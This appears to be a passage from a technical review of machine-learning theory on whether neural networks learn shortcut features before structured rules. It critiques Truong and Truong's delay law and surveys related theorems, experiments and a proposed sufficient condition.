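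An experiment on images provides stronger evidence that simple statistics can help. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) describes each image by the amplitudes and phases of the waves that make it up. In textures, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, while the phases carry edges and other higher-order structure. When a two-layer network learned to tell cotton from lace, swapping the phases between the classes made little difference at first but increased its errors later. The network therefore used amplitudes before phases, although the gap between the two stages was not large.

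This small gap is surprising given the theory. Ricci and colleagues proved that, in a model with equally strong frequencies, a single unit needs more than about N³ examples to learn from phases alone, where N is the number of pixels. For a 16 × 16 patch, that is about 17 million examples, ignoring constants.

Natural images have much stronger low frequencies than high frequencies, and the researchers tested whether this helps a network learn to use the phases. In one version of the texture data, they set every amplitude to 1. In another, they gave both classes the same natural amplitudes. The amplitudes could not identify the class in either version, but the network learned to use the phases much sooner with natural amplitudes. The simple structure in the images made the finer structure easier to learn.

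Learning order alone cannot identify a shortcut. In Edelman and colleagues' result, removing single-token statistics made the correct strategy appear earlier, whereas removing the natural differences between amplitudes slowed learning from phases. Most checkpoint studies include no such intervention.

### Early strategies that disappear

Models sometimes learn the more general strategy first and later lose it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled handwritten characters followed by a third to classify. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, so the model could copy its label from the context. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead store the labels in its weights.

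To test which strategy the model used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. A model that copies would then score 100%, and one that uses stored labels would score zero. Early in training, the model mostly copied. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and by the end the model followed the stored labels. It still used the context to narrow the choice of labels, so it had not switched to pure memorisation. The training settings listed for these runs include Adam but no weight decay.

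Whether this reverses the usual order depends on which rule the network is meant to learn, and the training data fit two. If the network is meant to handle characters with new labels, copying is the structured solution, and the network stopped using it. If it is meant to learn each character's permanent label, the later strategy is closer to the rule.

The two strategies also helped each other. Both used nearly the same second layer, and the switch between them came from changes in the first. Singh and colleagues found that copying could not emerge quickly on its own, but it could while the stored-label strategy was slowly developing. Copying persisted when the context contained the exact image to be classified.

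The number of different training tasks also affects whether and when transformers memorise. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that they memorised immediately when there were few tasks. With a moderate number, they approached the general solution before starting to memorise, and with many, they often kept the general solution. Memorising becomes impossible when there are enough tasks, as in the main setup of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), where training involves about 410 million contexts, each with its own way of assigning labels.

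### A code classifier that learned Spanish

Pretraining can also determine which feature a model uses in a later task. Researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, so language predicted the label perfectly in training (q = 0). They wanted a classifier for code, but when they tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language.

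They repeated the test with 37 features of text, combined into 663 pairs. They gave each feature a single strength score based on which features won in other pairs. These scores predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

A feature's strength correlated closely with how much it changed the model's internal activations just before the model answered (rank correlation 0.85). This supports the idea that availability affects which feature a model relies on. But the experiments covered only finished classifiers, so they don't show the order in which features were learned.

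When two features were about equally strong, the result was less predictable. About 40% of these runs produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on. The researchers also added training examples in which the two features conflicted, and labelled them according to the weaker feature. The number of these examples mattered more than their share of the training set, as in the linear models that could memorise their exceptions.

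## What a proof for ordinary deep networks would have to assume

Truong and Truong assume that training reaches the shortcut before the structured solution, an assumption they call *shortcut accessibility*. They give three reasons for it, based on weight norms, simplicity and flat regions of the loss, but say the conditions under which it holds are an open problem. They then work out how long the network takes to leave the shortcut.

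### A theory that assumes the order

The theory concerns the squared norm ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of all the weights. Among weights with zero training loss, it supposes that every shortcut solution has a squared norm of at least V_sc, and that some structured solution has a smaller one, at most V_st. At a shortcut solution the gradient is zero, so apart from noise only weight decay moves the weights. Each step multiplies them by 1 − 2ηλ, and their squared norm falls from V_sc to V_st in about

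T = ln(V_sc/V_st) / (4ηλ)

steps. Truong and Truong's *delay law* gives this time up to a constant factor. With η = 0.001 and a norm ratio of 37, the largest they report, T is about 9,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and 900,000 at λ = 0.001.

The norm can shrink without the network learning the rule. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes the predicted class, so the contraction in the proof changes no predictions. In practice, a gradient reappears as the outputs shrink and may lead the network to learn the rule, but the proof omits this gradient.

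Setting λ to zero does not extend the theory to training without a penalty. The delay becomes infinite, and the step size η would have to be zero, because the proof requires η ≤ λ/β. Here β limits how quickly the gradient can change (Truong and Truong call it L).

The formal definition of shortcut accessibility is also weaker than its description. It requires only that, at some step, the training loss is low and the squared norm is at least V_sc, and it sets no condition on the structured solution. A network could learn the structured solution at step 100 and still satisfy the definition at step 1,000 by scaling up its weights. Weights normally grow this way under cross-entropy without a penalty, as Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers.

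The main experiment, on CIFAR-10 with coloured borders and q = 0.05, does not clearly support the theory either. The theory predicts that networks keep the shortcut under weak decay and drop it under intermediate decay. Accuracy on images without borders was 58–69% under weak decay (λ from 0.001 to 0.01), 55–58% under intermediate decay (0.05 to 0.3) and 26–44% under strong decay (0.5 to 1.0). Weak decay did at least as well as intermediate decay, although a figure caption puts the peak in the intermediate range. The delay also did not scale as 1/λ. A ResNet18 with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, fit the prediction better, reaching 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 in single runs.

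Another comparison suggests that the norm is a poor guide to what a network has learned. Truong and Truong replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each image. The squared norm fell by about two thirds from its peak in both networks, but accuracy without borders was 78.1% with batch normalisation and 50.5% with group normalisation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about grokking: in a comparison that controlled for the norm, a fall in the entropy of the network's representation, not a growing norm, immediately preceded generalisation.

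### Norms, simplicity and flat basins

The argument from norms contradicts the theory's own definition, which gives the shortcut a larger norm than the structured solution. The argument is that random weights start small, so training first reaches the solution with the smaller norm, which is supposed to be the shortcut. Under the theory's definition, weights growing from near zero would pass the norm of the structured solution first. The same reversal appears in Truong and Truong's discussion of language models.

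Standard starting weights are not especially small in this sense. He initialisation, a common rule, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by its unit's number of inputs, so a layer's expected squared norm is twice its number of outputs. For the six-layer network in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the expected total is about 900. The squared norm peaked at 2,222 during training at λ = 0.1.

Which solution has the smaller norm depends on the task. In the two-coordinate linear model, where the rule has strength A = 1 and the cue has strength B = 2, the rule alone needs a weight of 1 and the cue alone needs a weight of ½, so their squared norms are 1 and 0.25. Swapping the strengths would swap the norms. A strong input needs only a small weight, which counts against Truong and Truong's argument that shortcuts need large weights because they rely on a few highly informative directions.

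Shortcuts, as defined here, need not be simple, so even if training fits simple functions first, it does not follow that it learns shortcuts first. The evidence cited for this argument from simplicity also mixes frequency, the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, and compressed size. The result on compressed size concerns networks with random weights. Belrose and colleagues distinguish studies of this kind from studies of training dynamics, and only the latter bear directly on learning order. The SGD network that Dragutinović and colleagues trained is a counterexample to the argument, because it learned to use handwritten digits before a single bright pixel.

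The remaining argument is that shortcuts occupy wide, flat basins that attract SGD from many starting points. Truong and Truong support it by citing the paper in which Dinh and colleagues raised the rescaling objection to flatness. In any case, where training ends does not determine whether S < R.

### Smoothness and finite steps

A loss is *L-smooth*, or β-smooth in the notation used here, if for any two settings of the weights

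‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖.

If the loss L is β-smooth, its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the parameters move. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then lowers the loss by at least η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L‖², so the loss falls whenever η < 2/β and the gradient is nonzero.

Smoothness also keeps gradient descent close to gradient flow when steps are small. If the gradient is never longer than G, then after time t (step size times number of steps) the two are at most

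(ηG/2)(e^(βt) − 1)

apart. In the two-coordinate model with A = 1, B = 2 and q = 0.05, β is 4.84 and G is about 2.1. At η = 0.01, the bound is 0.006 at t = 0.1, when the model already follows the cue. At t = 2.95, when the rule overtakes the cue, the bound is about 16,000. Gradient descent actually stays close to the flow in this model, but the general bound is useful only for S.

Tiny starting weights make the problem worse, because training takes longer to leave the first saddle. A local approximation works better near the saddle. For attention, *Focus and Dilution* (2026) shows that linearised equations near a saddle remain accurate for a time of order log(1/ε), where ε is the starting scale. In deeper networks, the saddle can be so flat that its second derivatives identify no escape direction, so Rawal and DeWeese had to use other methods. They proved their result for gradient flow, but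 in their experiments its predictions also held for gradient descent and SGD.

Ordinary networks are not β-smooth over the whole weight space. For the one-unit linear network f = vux with squared loss and inputs of variance 1, the second derivative with respect to u is v², which is unbounded. A proof therefore has to show that the weights stay in a bounded region until the hitting time.

ReLU units can make the loss non-smooth even in a bounded region. With one example x = y = 1, the loss ½(1 − ReLU(w))² has gradient 0 just below w = 0 and −1 just above it. Bantzis and colleagues avoid this problem near the origin because multiplying all the weights by a positive c multiplies the output by c to the power of the depth, but they assume that the direction of the weights converges.

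ReLU's kinks can also be essential to learning. In the XOR task of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the training signal for the rule comes from inputs near the kinks, so a proof that ignored those inputs to treat ReLU as smooth would lose that signal.

Finite steps raise a further problem. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives is its *sharpness*. As *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts, the classical guarantee that each step lowers the loss requires a sharpness below 2/η. In full-batch training, however, the sharpness often rises to 2/η and then oscillates around it, which is called the *edge of stability*. Ordinary gradient flow does not reproduce these oscillations, so *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes a modified flow to describe this behaviour.

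Not every training run reaches the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness rises only if it would settle above its initial value and the effective learning rate allows the increase. With large steps, gradient descent and gradient flow can end at different solutions. In the model of *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025), gradient descent reaches solutions with sharpness at most 2/η, while gradient flow from the same weights can reach one with sharpness above 4/η.

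Truong and Truong's step-size condition, η ≤ λ/β, rules out this regime almost entirely. At the edge of stability, β is at least about 2/η, so the condition would require a weight decay λ of about 2 or more. The largest weight decay in their experiments is 1.0.

### Why smoothness cannot decide the order

Smoothness can limit the error from finite steps, but it cannot determine which feature the network learns first. In the two-coordinate model, the matrix of second derivatives is

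| | Rule's weight | Cue's weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule's weight** | A² | AB(1 − 2q) |
| **Cue's weight** | AB(1 − 2q) | B² |

Exchanging A and B swaps the diagonal entries and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so β stays the same. Starting from zero weights, the rule's contribution grows at rate A² and the cue's at rate B²(1 − 2q), which is 0.9B² when q = 0.05.

| Strengths | β | Initial growth of the rule | Initial growth of the cue | Model follows at first |
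|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 2 | 4.84 | 1 | 3.6 | The cue |
| A = 2, B = 1 | 4.84 | 4 | 0.9 | The rule |

In the second case, gradient flow never follows the cue. A theorem that assumed only smoothness, a small step and a particular starting distribution would apply to both cases, so it could not prove S < R.

A similar argument applies to every architecture when the shortcut is perfect (q = 0). The cue and the rule then assign the same label to every training example. Swapping their names does not change the loss, the gradients or the starting weights, but it swaps S and R. Any proof of S < R must therefore assume something that distinguishes the two features.

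### What the existing theorems assume

The main theorems get their results from quite different assumptions.

| Theorem | Architecture | Loss | Starting weights | Steps | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | Any depth, infinite width | Squared, for the exact solution | Random, with layer inputs divided by √width | Gradient flow | Any finite set | Errors shrink at rates set by a fixed kernel |
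| Yang and colleagues | Two layers, non-linear | Squared | Close to the kernel regime | Finite | Core feature, cue and noise | Agreeing and conflicting examples separate early |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two layers, linear | Squared | Gaussian, very small | Gradient flow, near zero weights | Components of different strengths | The strongest component grows first |
| Rawal and DeWeese | Any depth, smooth units, one output | Squared | First r layers small; positive overlap with the signal | Gradient flow | E[yx] not zero | The output first grows along E[yx] |
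| Bantzis and colleagues | Deep ReLU | General differentiable loss | Gaussian, very small | Gradient flow | Finite set | In the fastest escape, deeper layers are nearly rank one |
| Abbe and colleagues | Two layers, smooth units | Squared | Set by the procedure | Modified SGD, one layer at a time | Gaussian inputs, nested products | Terms are learned in sequence |
| Qiu and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | Logistic | First layer at ±1, units in cancelling pairs | One large step, then the output layer only | Short parity as cue, long parity as rule | The network can learn the cue |
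| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Two-layer ReLU | Logistic | Below a power of 1/log d | η far below 1/log³ d, fresh batches | One-bit cue, XOR rule, q far below 1/log d | The network follows the cue on nearly all inputs |
| Yüksel and colleagues | Simplified attention | Squared | At least as much overlap with the strongest pattern as with any other | Gradient flow | Unlimited | All heads converge to the strongest pattern |
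| Truong and Truong | Any | β-smooth | Must lead to the shortcut | η ≤ λ/β | Two kinds of solution with different norms | How long the shortcut lasts |

Some theorems cover deep networks, but every theorem that includes a designed shortcut is limited to two layers. More general theorems also give less detail. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a simplicity bias from small weights without assuming any particular structure in the data. It relates the learned features to the extreme points of a simpler function of the data, but does not explicitly describe the features.

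Some of the assumptions are probably much stronger than necessary. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires a width well above log⁵ d, which is about 2,070 for 100 inputs, and a learning rate well below 1/log³ d, which is about 0.01. Their simulations showed the predicted phases with 10 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.05. These simulations do not contradict the theorem, because its conditions are asymptotic, but they suggest that the phases can also occur under weaker conditions.

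### A candidate theorem

A more general theorem can define both solutions by their predictions on balanced data and avoid norms and training loss altogether. Let c(x) be the shortcut's prediction, +1 or −1, and let f_t(x) be the network's output after t steps. One training step changes the output by

f_(t+1)(x) = f_t(x) + ηp_t(x) + e_t(x).

The *push* p_t(x) is the rate at which the output at x would change under gradient flow from the current weights. For squared loss, it is the average of (y′ − f_t(x′))K_t(x, x′) over the training examples (x′, y′), where K_t is the network's current kernel. The error e_t(x) contains all effects of finite steps and random batches.

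Choose a number of steps T. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a set G containing at least a share 1 − ε of balanced examples, for which the following conditions hold:

1. **Early signal.** At every step before T, the push on each example in G is towards the cue and has size at least m, so c(x)p_t(x) ≥ m > 0.
2. **Steps and noise.** For each example in G, the errors up to any step no later than T add up to at most b in magnitude.
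3. **Starting scale.** On G, the starting outputs are at most a in magnitude, and a + b < ηmT.
4. **No head start for the rule.** The network starts by giving the cue's answer, with an output larger than b, on conflicting examples in G that make up more than a share ε of all balanced examples.

Then S ≤ T < R with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first two conditions imply that c(x)f_t(x) is at least c(x)f_0(x) + ηmt − b on G. At step T this is at least −a + ηmT − b, which is positive, so the network gives the cue's answer on all of G and S ≤ T. The network also gives the cue's answer on the conflicting examples in the last condition at every step up to T, because their outputs start more than b on the cue's side of zero. It therefore differs from the rule on more than a share ε of balanced examples at each of these steps, so R > T.

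The proof is short because it assumes the condition on early signal, which is the hardest part to establish. In a deep network, K_t changes as the hidden layers learn, and nobody has proved in general that the push keeps pointing towards the cue until S. For smooth networks leaving the saddle at zero, Rawal and DeWeese's result suggests the simpler test of whether x·E[yx] has the same sign as the cue on nearly all balanced examples. In the two-coordinate model, this test gives the familiar condition B²(1 − 2q) > A².

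A proof would have to assume a starting scale that is neither too large nor too small. In the two-coordinate model with A = 1, B = 2 and q = 0.05, gradient flow from near zero pushes the outputs on conflicting examples towards the cue only until t ≈ 0.52, by which time they have moved by about 0.42. Starting outputs much larger than that could prevent the model from reaching the shortcut. If the starting weights are too small, the errors can exceed the starting outputs, and deep networks may take too long to leave the saddle.

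### What happens without each condition

Without a condition on the early signal, the ordering fails in the example with A = 2 and B = 1, where the model follows the rule from the start. The condition does not have to hold at every step, because a brief push in the wrong direction may not change any predictions. Nobody knows the weakest condition that would be enough for a deep network.

If the starting outputs are too large, training can miss the shortcut. For example, if the two-coordinate model with A = 1 and B = 2 starts with a contribution of 3 from the rule and −3.5 from the cue, it initially predicts the opposite of the cue. Under gradient flow, it reaches the rule by t ≈ 0.08 and never follows the cue.

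The weights themselves need not be tiny. A model with fixed features can learn the cue first when its weights barely move, provided its output starts near zero. Large starting weights can remove the stages of saddle-to-saddle learning, but there is no general result on whether they also reverse the order of S and R.

The rule can have a head start even when the starting scale is small. If both weights of the two-coordinate model come from the same bell curve centred on zero, the untrained model already follows the rule in about 15% of cases at any scale, and in those cases R is 0. With many irrelevant inputs, a random network is much less likely to match either solution at the start.

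The signs of the starting weights can also matter, so Rawal and DeWeese's theorem needs a condition on them. In the one-unit network f = vux, if x correlates positively with the label and the weights start at u = −v, gradient flow takes both weights to the saddle at zero. The network then learns nothing, so S is infinite. This exact start has probability zero, but nearby starts can cause long delays. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that SGD corrects the signs, but their proof has no counterpart for deep networks.

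Batch noise can also break the order. Suppose the two-coordinate model starts at zero with A = 1, B = 2 and q = 0.05, and trains on one example at a time with a small step. If the first example conflicts with the cue and the second agrees with it, the cue's contributions almost cancel while the rule's contributions add up. The model then follows the rule after two steps without ever following the cue. This happens in about 4.8% of runs, so no theorem for this setting can have a smaller δ. Larger batches make it less likely.

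With large steps, S < R can hold even when the network follows the shortcut only briefly. For the same model with full batches, gradient descent is stable up to η ≈ 0.41. At η = 0.4, the model follows the cue after one step and the rule after two, then keeps alternating until step 11 and settles on the rule. A theorem for large steps should therefore require the network to stay near the shortcut for some time. Nobody has shown whether training at the edge of stability can reverse the order in a deep network.

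The conclusion also depends on ordinary gradient steps. Spectral descent can finish learning a weak component before a strong one, so a stronger signal does not guarantee that a component is learned first. A proof for other optimisers would have to define the push in terms of the actual update instead of the gradient.

Phase I of LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires neither smooth units nor a very small q, so a network can learn the shortcut first without them.
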